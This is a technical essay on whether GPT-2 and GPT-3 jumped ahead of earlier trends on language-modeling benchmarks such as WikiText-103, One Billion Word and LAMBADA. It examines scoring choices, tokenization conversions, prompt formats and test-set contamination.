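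The arrival of Transformers accounts for most of that 0.35. Before them, from December 2016 to March 2018, the record fell by about 0.19 nats a year. Extending that slower line puts GPT-2 about 1.8 years ahead, close to the 1.6 years on Penn Treebank. But it also puts Transformer-XL 1.6 years ahead. On WikiText-103, in other words, GPT-2 was roughly as far beyond the older networks as it was on Penn Treebank, and someone else had got nearly as far a month earlier with a much smaller model trained on the benchmark's own text. (The slower line covers only fifteen months, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust.)

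Only the largest of the four GPT-2 models set a record on WikiText-103. Radford and colleagues reported a perplexity of 26.37 for the 345-million-parameter model, much worse than Baevski and Auli's smaller Transformer, and even the 762-million-parameter model trailed it at 22.05. For a model of a given size, training on text like the benchmark's helped more than training on a great deal of other text. But OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, so the largest model matched models trained for the benchmark without having trained on Wikipedia itself. Some further training on Wikipedia would presumably have lowered its perplexity, and Radford and colleagues said they did not know how much fine-tuning could improve the model.

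Two months later, other researchers applied dynamic evaluation to Transformer-XL and lowered its perplexity from 18.3 to 16.4. Models trained only on WikiText-103 had thus passed GPT-2 almost immediately, and they continued to improve. *GNN-LM* (2021) reached 14.8 by combining Baevski and Auli's Transformer with methods that look up similar passages in the training text, and *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) reached 13.29 with an ensemble of seven published models. On Penn Treebank, by contrast, models trained only on the benchmark were still seven perplexity points worse than GPT-2 at the end of 2022.

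*GNN-LM* describes 14.8 as a new state of the art, but this is true only among models trained solely on the benchmark's training text. Nvidia had reported 10.8 in September 2019 for Megatron-LM, a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft had reported 10.2 in February 2020 for the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Megatron-LM improved on the April record by 0.42 nats in five months, about nine times GPT-2's gain, which put it about nine months ahead of the 2016–2019 trend. Unlike GPT-2's training data, Megatron-LM's included Wikipedia, apart from the benchmark's test articles, so the models differed in more than size. Still, Megatron-LM is a better example than GPT-2 of a sudden advance by a large general-purpose model on this benchmark.

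### One Billion Word

One Billion Word was the only one of eight language-modeling datasets on which GPT-2 did not set a record. GPT-2's perplexity was 42.16, while Transformer-XL had scored 21.8 (0.66 nats lower) a month earlier with about half as many parameters.

GPT-2 was at least three years behind the record on this benchmark. In 2013, when the benchmark appeared, Chelba and colleagues scored 67.6 with a 5-gram model and 43.8 with their best combination of models. GPT-2 barely beat the combination, and its smallest version did worse than the 5-gram model. By 2016 a single LSTM with about a billion parameters had reached 30.0, and in 2018 Baevski and Auli lowered that to 23.0 with a Transformer of about the same size.

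| | WikiText-103 | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|
| Record before GPT-2 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-2, 117M parameters | 37.50 | 75.20 |
| GPT-2, 345M | 26.37 | 55.72 |
| GPT-2, 762M | 22.05 | 44.58 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 17.48 | 42.16 |

Radford and colleagues offered two likely reasons. One Billion Word has the most training text of any benchmark they tried, which helps the models trained on it, and shuffling its sentences removes "all long-range structure". Dauphin and colleagues put the average sentence length at 20 words, compared with about 4,000 words for an article in WikiText-103, so a model that can use a thousand tokens of earlier text has almost no related text to use in One Billion Word.

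GPT-2's scores give this some support. Doubling the model from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered its loss by 0.23 nats on WikiText-103 but by only 0.06 on One Billion Word, as one would expect if the larger model was mainly better at using long context. But this is only one comparison, and the two previous increases in size had helped about as much on One Billion Word as on WikiText-103.

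Shuffling can explain why GPT-2 lost an advantage, but not why it trailed the other models by 0.66 nats, because they had to predict the same isolated sentences. The other models also had the advantage of training on roughly 800 million words of news from the same source and period as the test set, already split into single sentences, while GPT-2 was trained on whole web pages. Their training set also overlapped more with the test set. Radford and colleagues found that it contained 13.2% of the test set's eight-word sequences, while GPT-2's training data contained 3.8%.

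This score does not show that GPT-2 was three years behind at predicting English, because mismatched training data can make it look that late. The Penn Treebank figure calls for similar caution, since the shortage of training data on that benchmark can make GPT-2 look early.

### GPT-2's gain and the size of the training set

If GPT-2's advantage came from having more text than its rivals, its gain should shrink as a benchmark's own training set grows, and it mostly does. The table lists the benchmarks by size and adds WikiText-2, a smaller companion to WikiText-103 that Merity and colleagues released at the same time.

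| Benchmark | Words in its training set | Previous record | GPT-2 | GPT-2's gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 46.54 | 35.76 | +0.26 |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 39.14 | 18.34 | +0.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 18.3 | 17.48 | +0.05 |
| One Billion Word | about 800 million | 21.8 | 42.16 | −0.66 |

The most informative comparison is between WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, because they use the same 60 test articles. They differ in how much training text they supply and in how many rare words they replace with a placeholder. GPT-2, which trained on neither, scored about the same on both. The previous record perplexities were 39.14 on WikiText-2 and 18.3 on WikiText-103. GPT-2 therefore beat the WikiText-2 record by fifteen times as much as the WikiText-103 record, and the difference comes almost entirely from the strength of the earlier models.

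Grave and colleagues had seen the effect of training data on this test text two years earlier. Their plain LSTM scored 99.3 when trained on WikiText-2 and 48.7 when trained on WikiText-103, an improvement of 0.71 nats. GPT-2's gains on the two benchmarks also differ by 0.71 nats. The exact match is a coincidence, since the record-holders were different kinds of model, but the LSTM result shows that training data alone can produce a difference this large. If anything, the LSTM comparison understates the effect, because WikiText-2's smaller vocabulary makes it the easier version of the test.

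Grave and colleagues also found that their cache helped less when the LSTM had more training text, lowering perplexity by about 30% on WikiText-2 but 16% on WikiText-103. They concluded that researchers should compare methods on relatively large datasets. By that standard, WikiText-103 is a better benchmark than Penn Treebank for judging whether GPT-2 broke the trend.

The text8 benchmark, a Wikipedia extract of about 17 million words that researchers usually score by the character, also fits the pattern. GPT-2 lowered the record from 1.08 to 0.98 bits per character. At about six characters per word, counting spaces, that is a gain of roughly 0.4 nats per word. This falls between the gains on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, as the size of text8's training set would predict.

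Penn Treebank does not fit this pattern. It has less than half as much training text as WikiText-2, so GPT-2's gain should have been larger there, but it was only a third as large. The most likely reason is the benchmark's heavy use of placeholders, which make up 4.8% of its words, compared with 2.6% in WikiText-2 and 0.4% in WikiText-103. Models trained on the benchmark learn where to expect placeholders, but GPT-2 had hardly ever encountered one. Penn Treebank also lacks capitals and punctuation, but that can't be the main obstacle, because GPT-2 did well on text8, which lacks them too but has no placeholders. Subject matter may also contribute, since WebText probably contains more writing like Wikipedia's than like 1980s financial news.

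One Billion Word fits the pattern partly for reasons unrelated to size, since its sentences are shuffled and its news dates from 2011. A plot of the four gains against training-set size would therefore be misleading as a general law. But the WikiText comparison holds the test text fixed, and the best methods of the time, given 100 million words, had nearly matched GPT-2's score before its release. This supports the narrower conclusion that a large margin over models trained on one or two million words, as on Penn Treebank, is weak evidence of a large margin over the best methods.

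A defender of GPT-2's importance could reply that 100 million words of carefully chosen text is a demanding requirement. Transformer-XL needed a separate training run for each benchmark, while a single GPT-2 model set records on seven of the eight without any benchmark-specific training. That is an advance in generality, but these records don't measure it because there were no earlier attempts to compare it with.

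### Where GPT-3 would have fallen

The best substitute for a GPT-3 score comes from DeepMind. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained six Transformers of different sizes, the largest of which they called Gopher. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. Before training, they removed documents that closely resembled the WikiText-103 test text. They then tested the models zero-shot:

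| Parameters | Perplexity on WikiText-103 (validation set) |
|---|---|
| 44M | 41.54 |
| 117M | 28.01 |
| 417M | 19.48 |
| 1.4B | 14.29 |
| 7.1B | 10.81 |
| 280B (Gopher) | 8.12 |

These scores are for the validation set, a separate group of 60 articles that researchers use for tuning, while the records above are for the test set. Test perplexities seem to run only 3% or 4% higher. Baevski and Auli's best model scored 17.97 on validation and 18.70 on test, and Transformer-XL scored 17.7 and 18.3, according to the NLP-progress leaderboard.

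GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, falls between the last two rows, much nearer to Gopher. A straight line between them, with loss plotted against the logarithm of size, gives an estimate of 8.4 on the validation set, or about 8.7 on the test set. GPT-3's true figure might well have been higher, because Rae and colleagues compared the two models on 18 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of test text, and Gopher predicted better on 16 of them. But it would be surprising if GPT-3 had done worse than DeepMind's 7.1-billion-parameter model, which is 25 times smaller. That gives a range of roughly 8.5 to 11 on the test set.

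At a perplexity of 8.7, GPT-3 would have improved on GPT-2 by 0.70 nats, more than its 0.56-nat improvement on Penn Treebank. But the WikiText-103 record had been falling much faster, so GPT-3 would have been only about nine months ahead of the pre-GPT-2 trend, compared with three years on Penn Treebank. At the upper end of the range, it would not have been ahead of the trend.

Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG had also made most of that gain already. Rae and colleagues give the best earlier language-model score on WikiText-103 as 0.640 bits per byte, compared with 0.566 for Gopher. If 0.566 corresponds to Gopher's perplexity of 8.12, then 0.640 is about 10.7, in line with Nvidia's and Microsoft's figures. A score of 8.7 for GPT-3 would have been a gain of 0.16 nats over Turing-NLG's 10.2 in three and a half months. The record had been falling by about 0.41 nats a year since the end of 2016, so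 GPT-3 would have been about a month ahead of the trend.

Gopher's smaller relatives also show how much better a model of GPT-2's size could do. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 14.29, which is about 0.17 nats better than GPT-2 after allowing for the easier validation set. The two models are nearly the same size and have similar designs, but DeepMind's was trained on a larger and more varied collection of text, 2% of it from Wikipedia. Some of the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would therefore have been possible without a larger model, but most of it would not, since going from 1.4 billion to 280 billion parameters lowered the loss by a further 0.57 nats.

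## Record scores on LAMBADA

GPT-3's lead looks largest on LAMBADA. In February 2020 the record was 68.0% of last words correct. Three and a half months later, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without any worked examples and 86.4% with several. In 2019, GPT-2 had scored 34 percentage points higher than earlier language models that could answer with any word, but only 4 points higher than the best earlier system of any kind. For both models, the size of the lead depends a lot on how much help a system gets in working out what kind of word the test requires.

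### A passage that needs its context

*Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2019) discusses a LAMBADA passage that opens with Tony falsely telling Jon that Elizabeth has been asking after him. Tony wants Jon to leave so that he can talk to Ezekiel alone, and the passage then mentions four other people. In the last sentence, Jon replies that Elizabeth will surely find him, "trying to cut short the conversation with" Tony, whose name is the missing word.

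The last sentence mentions only Jon, so almost any name would fit. The whole passage contains eight names. To choose among them, a reader has to work out that Tony spoke the opening line, that the "you" in it was Jon, and that Jon is now answering him. One version of Cheng and Erk's model, which they trained with faulty information about which words refer to which person, guessed "Ezekiel".

Paperno and colleagues kept only passages like this, and only those that simple language models did poorly on, so early scores were close to zero by design. The best of the five language models they tested got 0.1% of the last words right. Picking a random capitalized word from the passage got 7.3%, because so many of the answers are names. The five models were reasonably good at ordinary prediction, and the best of them got 21.9% on about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels.

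### Choosing among the words in the passage

The first big improvement came from restricting the answer to words already in the passage. Zewei Chu and colleagues introduced this approach in October 2016, when they began treating LAMBADA as a reading-comprehension exercise. A typical system of this kind represents each word in the passage as a list of numbers that reflects its surroundings, and does the same for the unfinished last sentence. It scores how well each word matches the sentence and turns the scores into probabilities. If a word occurs more than once, the system adds up the probabilities of its occurrences. It then picks the word with the highest total.

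Choosing the answer only from words in the passage cuts the candidates from tens of thousands to a few dozen. It also limits the score to about 81%, because the other 19% of answers don't appear in the passage. Chu and colleagues reached 49.0%, and other groups raised the record to 55.69% by early 2018.

Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, then reached 59.23% by helping the system keep track of people. They labeled words with simple facts, such as whether the word named a person and who was speaking the line it appeared in. They also trained the system on a second task, predicting names that recur in a passage. The labels accounted for most of the improvement, raising their basic system's score from 55.60% to 59.05%.

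*Universal Transformers* (2018) shows how much the narrower choice of answers raised scores. The paper introduced a variant of the Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, using more steps for some words than for others. The model scored 56.25% as a reading-comprehension system, but 19% as an ordinary language model, which could answer with any word. An ordinary Transformer and an LSTM both scored 0.0% when tested as language models.

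The table gives the main scores and the help each system had. (A stop-word filter removes very common words, such as "the", from the candidates.)

| Date | System | Accuracy | Help in choosing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Best of five language models | 0.1% | None |
| Oct 2016 | Chu and colleagues' reading-comprehension system | 49.0% | Only words in the passage |
| July 2018 | Universal Transformer | 19% | None |
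| July 2018 | Universal Transformer | 56.25% | Only words in the passage |
| Oct 2018 | Hoang and colleagues | 59.23% | Only words in the passage |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 52.66% | None |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 63.24% | Stop-word filter |
| Sept 2019 | Megatron-LM | 66.51% | None |
| Nov 2019 | Cheng and Erk | 63.71% | Only words in the passage |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | 67.98% | None |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, zero-shot | 76.2% | None |
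| May 2020 | GPT-3, one-shot | 72.5% | One solved example |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, few-shot | 86.4% | Several solved examples |

### GPT-2 and the stop-word filter

On its own, GPT-2 got 52.66% of the last words right. That was nearly three times the best earlier score for an unrestricted language model, but 6.6 points below the record set by Hoang and colleagues. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were sensible continuations of the passage but could not have been the last word of the sentence.

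In the passage about Tony and Jon, for example, "the conversation with" could easily continue with "the", as in "the conversation with the older man". Nothing in an ordinary language model's input indicates that the next word must end the sentence. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "Tony" 0.25, "his" 0.10 and "Ezekiel" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Its top answer, "the", counts as wrong, even though "Tony" is the most probable of the words that could end the sentence.

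Radford and colleagues dealt with this by removing stop words from the candidates and taking the most probable remaining word. In the example, that word is "Tony". The filter removes very few correct answers. Lists of stop words usually include pronouns, which could end a sentence, but Paperno and colleagues found that only 0.3% of LAMBADA's answers are pronouns. With the filter, GPT-2 scored 63.24%, 4 points above the record. Radford and colleagues also considered limiting GPT-2 to words in the passage, as the reading-comprehension systems did, but this lowered its score because 19% of answers don't appear in the passage.

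The earlier record-holders had more help than GPT-2, so its record seems to stand even though the filter could be seen as a hint about the test. Their candidates came only from the passage, and they trained on roughly 700,000 passages from novels in the same collection. According to Cheng and Erk, researchers had also removed the training passages that ended in a stop word, which gave these systems their own version of the filter. It therefore seems fair to compare GPT-2's filtered score of 63.24% with the earlier 59.23%, since both systems had help, and its unfiltered 52.66% with 19%, since neither did. It would not be fair to compare the filtered score with the 19%.

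The two fair comparisons differ greatly on how far GPT-2 was ahead of trend. From October 2016 to October 2018, the overall record rose by about 5 points a year. At that rate, GPT-2's 4-point gain would have taken about nine months. It came four months after the previous record, so GPT-2 was about five months ahead. Among unrestricted language models, accuracy had risen from 0.1% to 19% in two years, or about 9 points a year, which puts GPT-2 three years ahead. Five months is the better figure for judging whether the record broke its trend, because the other trend consists of two scores, one of them practically zero, and AI Impacts excludes such cases for good reason.

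Specialized systems also caught up quickly, as they had on WikiText-103. In November 2019, Cheng and Erk averaged 63.71% over four training runs with a model that had 2.6 million trainable parameters, or 96 million including a ready-made component they left unchanged. They trained part of the model to link each mention of a person to the other mentions of that person, using automatically generated labels. They called the result a new state of the art, but Megatron-LM had scored higher two months earlier.

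Later evidence suggests that pre-training can teach language models to follow characters through a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds human-level tracking of people and things in stories in a model with only 410 million parameters. Hoang and colleagues had suspected that plain neural models struggle to learn such long-distance links, though they allowed that better pre-training might help. Cheng and Erk's success might suggest that GPT-2 had this weakness. The 2026 paper is limited evidence about GPT-2, because its test is not LAMBADA and its model may have had much better training. But its result fits with Radford and colleagues' observation that many of GPT-2's errors came from not knowing that the sentence was about to end.

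### The perplexity baseline

Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2 cut perplexity on LAMBADA's last word from 99.8 to 8.63, and cited Grave and colleagues' work on cache models for the 99.8. However, Grave and colleagues give no such figure for LAMBADA. Their cache model scored 138 on LAMBADA's development set and 129 on a control set of unfiltered passages. The closest number in their paper is 99.9, the same model's perplexity on text8, which appears in a table right next to the LAMBADA results. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong number.

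The mistake made GPT-2's gain look smaller than it was. The lowest earlier perplexity on the test set seems to be 142, from *Universal Transformers*, which also reported 134 on the development set. GPT-2's improvement over 142 is 2.80 nats instead of 2.45. Either figure is several times its gain on any other benchmark.

However, a simple change to a model can greatly lower its perplexity on LAMBADA. Grave and colleagues' LSTM had a perplexity of 4,088 on the development set before they added a cache, which does little more than raise the probability of words that have already appeared. The cache improved the score by 3.4 nats, more than GPT-2's whole gain. On the control set, it raised the LSTM's perplexity from 94 to 129. The results differ because 83% of the development passages contain their answer, compared with 14% of the control passages. A model that learns to favor words already in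 the passage gains several nats without predicting ordinary fiction any better.

The record is also too sparse to establish a trend. Most groups working on LAMBADA were trying to improve accuracy and did not report perplexity. Between December 2016 and July 2018, the best perplexity on the development set fell only from 138 to 134, a rate based on just two papers. At that rate, GPT-2 would have been nearly 150 years ahead, easily a "large" discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

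### Two versions of the text

Another weakness of GPT-2's 4-point lead in accuracy is that the systems were not all tested on the same text. The passages that Hoang and colleagues print are entirely in lower case, with "don't" split into "do" and "n't". Radford and colleagues used a version without this processing, as did Nvidia for Megatron-LM. Ordinary capitals and punctuation might help any model, because capitals mark names and nearly half of LAMBADA's answers are names. They should help GPT-2 in particular, because it learned from web pages, which are written that way.

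This didn't necessarily give GPT-2 an unfair advantage. The reading-comprehension systems had trained on processed text, and it may well be fairest to test each system on the kind of text it had trained on. But the 4-point lead is small enough that the choice of version might explain much of it. That choice is much less likely to explain the 34-point lead over earlier language models.

### Were larger models still helping?

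In the year after GPT-2, two larger models set records. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* (2019) reported 66.51% for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, using a strict rule that counted a multi-token answer as correct only if the model got every token right. Microsoft then announced a model with 17 billion parameters in *Turing-NLG* (2020), which scored 67.98% according to the article *bigger is better*.

Yonatan Bisk and co-authors argued in 2020 that these results showed diminishing returns, because doubling the model's size had raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues quote their conclusion that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The successive records seem to support Bisk and co-authors, with GPT-2 at 63.24%, Megatron-LM at 66.51% and Turing-NLG at 67.98%.

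Part of this slowdown comes from the stop-word filter. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had used the filter for GPT-2's score, while Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG had not used it. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.66%, Megatron-LM 66.51% and Turing-NLG 67.98%. Megatron-LM therefore improved on GPT-2 by nearly 14 points, not 3, so larger models had been helping a great deal until the step to Turing-NLG.

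That last step was also an odd basis for generalizing. Microsoft copied Megatron-LM's training schedule to make Turing-NLG comparable, so both models trained on about 157 billion tokens of similar text. The comparison therefore tested only what happens when a model doubles in size without more training text, not whether expanding everything by orders of magnitude would help.

GPT-3 was ten times as large as Turing-NLG and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Its zero-shot score of 76.2% was 8.2 points higher, which Brown and colleagues presented as evidence that scaling was still promising.

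| Step | Growth in parameters | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no filter) to Megatron-LM | 5.5 times | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG | 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Turing-NLG to GPT-3 (zero-shot) | 10 times | 8.2 | 2.4 |

Bisk and co-authors wrongly predicted that more scaling would achieve little on this test, because they drew a general conclusion from a single doubling. Their observation had some merit, since each doubling on the way to GPT-3 brought less than half as many points as on the way to Megatron-LM. But some slowing is inevitable on a measure that can't exceed 100%, and the models differed in training data as well as size.

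### Why fill-in-the-blank raised GPT-3's score

GPT-3's few-shot score of 86.4% came from presenting the test differently. In the zero-shot version, GPT-3, like GPT-2, gets a passage without its last word, and "the" may continue the passage well but still be the wrong answer.

For the few-shot version, Brown and colleagues turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. One of their examples is "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The prompt contains several solved exercises like this, followed by an unsolved one that ends at the arrow.

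GPT-3 still predicts how the text continues, but the solved exercises change which continuation is most likely. In each one, the arrow is followed by exactly one word, which completes a sentence. An answer such as "the" would break this pattern, so it becomes less likely and words like "Tony" become more likely. The full stop after the blank also shows that the missing word ends the sentence. The solved exercises, which came from LAMBADA's development set, probably also suggest that the answer is often a name from earlier in the passage.

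GPT-3's perplexity on the last word was 3.00 zero-shot and 1.92 few-shot, so the typical probability it gave to the right word (the geometric mean) rose from 0.33 to 0.52. For GPT-2, that probability was 0.12.

With one example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, almost 4 points below its zero-shot score, and one-shot did worse than zero-shot at every model size. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models need several examples to recognize the pattern. Until they do, the blank and the arrow are an unusual interruption in a story. Even with several examples, the format lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models, which has 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points.

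### How much of the gain came from the format

GPT-3's few-shot score was 18.4 points above Turing-NLG's. The simplest way to divide this lead is to start with the two models' zero-shot scores, where GPT-3 was ahead by 8.2 points. On this count, the new format and its examples added the other 10.2 points, a little over half of the lead.

Another way is to estimate what Turing-NLG would have scored with a stop-word filter. Microsoft didn't publish such a score, but GPT-2's results allow a guess. The filter raised GPT-2's accuracy by 10.6 points, removing about 22% of its errors. Turing-NLG would have scored about 75% if the filter had removed the same share of its errors, or nearly 79% if it had added the same number of points. GPT-3's lead would then have been between 8 and 11 points, so this estimate also attributes about half of the 18 points to the model.

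The division isn't perfectly clean, because the format only helps models that can use it. The same prompt lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by ten, so some of the format's contribution reflects an ability that the smallest model lacked. But GPT-3 didn't need its full size to benefit, since a version with 2.7 billion parameters, less than a sixth of Turing-NLG's size, also beat Turing-NLG with the few-shot format.

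How far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend depends on which of its scores one uses and whether one measures progress by points gained or errors removed. Between October 2016 and October 2018, the record score rose by about 5 points a year, and the share of wrong answers fell by about 11% a year.

| GPT-3 score | Years ahead, by points gained | Years ahead, by errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 76.2% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
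| Few-shot, 86.4% | 3.2 | 7.2 |

Errors are probably the better unit here, because points become harder to gain as accuracy approaches its limit. Chu and colleagues put human accuracy at about 86%, which would mean that few-shot GPT-3 had already matched people. The limit on the score is therefore likely to be well below 100%, and 7.2 years may be too low. (Some LAMBADA passages were also in GPT-3's training data, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference.)

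The few-shot score is the right one for a forecaster who wanted to know when a machine would reach 86% on LAMBADA by any means, and by that standard GPT-3 came closer to a ten-year jump than it did on Penn Treebank. But showing a model the answer format was new to this benchmark, and nobody had tried it on Turing-NLG or Megatron-LM. The zero-shot lead of one to two years is therefore a more reliable measure of how much better GPT-3 was than the models before it.

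## Whether scores from different years can be compared

Researchers scored the record-holders in different ways, and some of their choices can change the same model's perplexity by 10% or more. GPT-2 set its WikiText-103 record by such a small margin that one of these choices could account for it. Its lead on Penn Treebank is more secure, though it ranges from a few months to more than two years depending on the scoring. GPT-3's gain on Penn Treebank is larger than any of these scoring effects. Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, is a separate problem. GPT-3 has no WikiText-103 score because of it, but it probably had little effect on the scores that OpenAI published.

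### From tokens to words

Perplexity depends on whether the loss is averaged per token or per word. GPT-2 and its successors predict tokens, and a text has more tokens than words. For the WikiText-103 test set, *Megatron-LM* gives 270,329 tokens and 245,566 words, or 1.10 tokens per word. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) gives about the same ratio for WebText.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.60 nats per token on that test set. To get its perplexity per word, one works out the total loss and divides it by the number of words:

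$$\frac{2.60 \times 270{,}329}{245{,}566} = 2.86 \text{ nats per word}, \qquad e^{2.86} \approx 17.5.$$

Skipping this step would give a perplexity of $e^{2.60}$, or 13.5, and make the model look 0.26 nats better than it is. That error is as large as GPT-2's entire gain on Penn Treebank.

OpenAI and Nvidia both converted their 2019 models' scores to per-word figures. Brown and colleagues compare GPT-3's 20.50 with GPT-2's 35.76 as the same measurement, so it is presumably per word too. The two models split text into tokens in the same way, as *The Pile* (2021) points out, so their scores are comparable as long as both use the same unit. If the 20.50 were per token, the per-word figure would be about 28, and GPT-3's gain over GPT-2 would shrink from 0.56 nats to 0.25. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made this mistake, but it would weaken GPT-3's result more than any other single scoring error.

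Even experts make mistakes when comparing scores from different tokenizations. Merity (2019), who had led the work that created WikiText-103, withdrew such a comparison on that dataset in *Single Headed Attention RNN* because the first version of the paper had normalized the scores incorrectly.

Merity also argued that even a correct conversion may favor models that predict pieces of words. If a sentence could name either Dumbledore or Gandalf as the one who died, a word-level model has to predict the whole name at once, while a model that predicts pieces is given the correct first piece before it predicts the second. But seeing the first piece doesn't by itself raise the probability of the word, because the probabilities of the pieces are multiplied together. If the model gives "Dumb" a probability of 0.5 and then "ledore" a probability of 1, the word gets 0.5, the same as from a word-level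 model that gives each wizard 0.5. Predicting pieces may well make rare words easier to learn, but that is a real improvement in prediction and should count toward the score.

Some recent papers avoid the problem by reporting perplexity per byte, since the number of bytes depends only on the text. *zip2zip* (2025) does this because perplexity per token is unsuitable for comparing models with different tokenizers. Other papers still report it per token, such as *Latent-Autoregressive GP-VAE Language Model* (2025), which scores WikiText-2 per GPT-2 token in sequences of only 64 tokens. Its results therefore can't be added to a chart of the older records.

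### Cleaning the benchmark text

Preparing benchmark text leaves artifacts, such as punctuation separated from the preceding word, that were rare in GPT-2's training data. Radford and colleagues therefore wrote de-tokenizers, rules that turn the text back into something closer to normal writing.

Radford and colleagues' cleaning rules are invertible, meaning the original text can be recovered exactly from the cleaned version. Otherwise the score would be worthless, since a rule could make the test easier by deleting awkward words. Because the cleaned text contains the same information as the original, the model's total loss on it can stand in for the loss on the original. They still divided this total by the number of words in the original text.

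De-tokenizers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. If that range applies to both benchmarks, GPT-2 would have scored between 20.0 and 22.5 on WikiText-103 without them, well behind the previous record, Transformer-XL's 18.3. On Penn Treebank it would have scored between 38.3 and 40.8, still better than the previous record of 46.54. Using de-tokenizers was reasonable, because the models GPT-2 was compared with had already learned the quirks of the tokenized text in training.

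Penn Treebank's placeholder for unknown words, `<unk>`, causes a similar problem. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) splits it into its five characters, because perplexity rises significantly if a tokenizer treats it as a special symbol that the model can't predict. Placeholders make up 4.8% of the benchmark's words, so an extra 5 nats on each would add 0.24 nats to the average per word. Splitting them also makes any per-token score look better, because it adds several tokens that are very easy to predict from the first character.

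### How much earlier text the model gets

GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, but the test sets are much longer. The quickest way to score it is to split the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, but then the first tokens in each block have little context. The alternative is a sliding window, which moves forward by less than its own length and scores only the new tokens. Nvidia moved its window 32 tokens at a time, so every prediction after the first window had at least 992 tokens of context.

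How the text is divided for scoring makes a large difference. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reports that the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 when the text is split into separate blocks, and 16.44 with a window that moves 512 tokens at a time. The moving window lowers the loss by 0.17 nats for the same model on the same text.

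Radford and colleagues do not state how far their window moved, but they probably used overlapping windows. Hugging Face remarks that its own score of 19.44, from separate blocks, is about the same as the 19.93 they reported for this model. The match is a coincidence, because the 19.93 is per word on cleaned text and the 19.44 is per token on uncleaned text. At 1.10 tokens per word, 19.44 becomes about 26, and the sliding-window score of 16.44 becomes about 22. De-tokenizers lower the score by 2.5 to 5 points, which is enough to bring 22 down to about 19.93 but not 26. This is a rough inference from two scores.

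Smaller details of the code barely change the scores. An earlier version of Hugging Face's guide averaged the losses slightly differently and gave 19.64 and 16.53, both within about 1% of the later figures.

GPT-3 is a better model than GPT-2 partly because it can use 2,048 tokens of context, up from 1,024. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of several hundred published scores, estimates that each year longer contexts lowered loss by 10% to 60% as much as better algorithms did. Differences in context make scores misleading only when testers give the same model different amounts of text.

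### Adapting to the test text

Dynamic evaluation, which updates a model's weights during the test, gave GPT-2's competitors an advantage because OpenAI didn't use it. It lowered the mixture-of-softmaxes model's loss on Penn Treebank by 0.13 nats, about a year of progress at the old rate.

The Penn Treebank records of 2017 and 2018 used dynamic evaluation, while the 2014 record did not, so the technique also makes the old trend look steeper. Without it, the trend runs from 78.4 in September 2014 to 54.44 in November 2017, or 0.12 nats a year. GPT-2 is then 2.4 years ahead of trend instead of 1.6. (This is probably a little too high, because it leaves out whatever FRAGE would have scored without adaptation.)

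The lower figure seems better for a forecaster, who wants to know the best score anyone could get by any method. The higher one is better for comparing the models themselves. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a long context has some of the same effect as updating the weights. A name or topic from earlier in an article changes GPT-2's predictions even though its weights stay fixed.

### Test text in GPT-2's training data

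To check for contamination, Radford and colleagues stored the eight-word sequences of WebText in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to test whether an item has been stored. Bloom filters can produce false matches, but they kept the chance of one below one in 100 million. They ignored capitals and punctuation so that they wouldn't miss matches because of formatting. Then they looked up every eight-word sequence from each test set, and also checked the test sets against the benchmarks' own training sets.

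| Test set | Sequences also in the benchmark's own training set | Sequences also in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia with its markup) | 7.50% | 6.31% |

On four of the six benchmarks, more of the test text appeared in the benchmark's own training set than in WebText, GPT-2's training set. WikiText-103's training set contains one of the 60 test articles. Many of the matches with WebText were common phrases, but Radford and colleagues also found longer copied passages.

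The overlap between GPT-2's training data and the Penn Treebank test set is too small to explain GPT-2's lead. If GPT-2 had perfectly memorized the 0.88% of words that overlap, its average loss would have fallen by about 0.03 nats, but its lead was 0.26 nats. On WikiText-103, the same calculation gives 0.07 nats, which is more than GPT-2's lead of 0.05. But the competing models' training data had nearly four times as much overlap with that test set, so removing the overlapping text for every model would probably widen GPT-2's lead.

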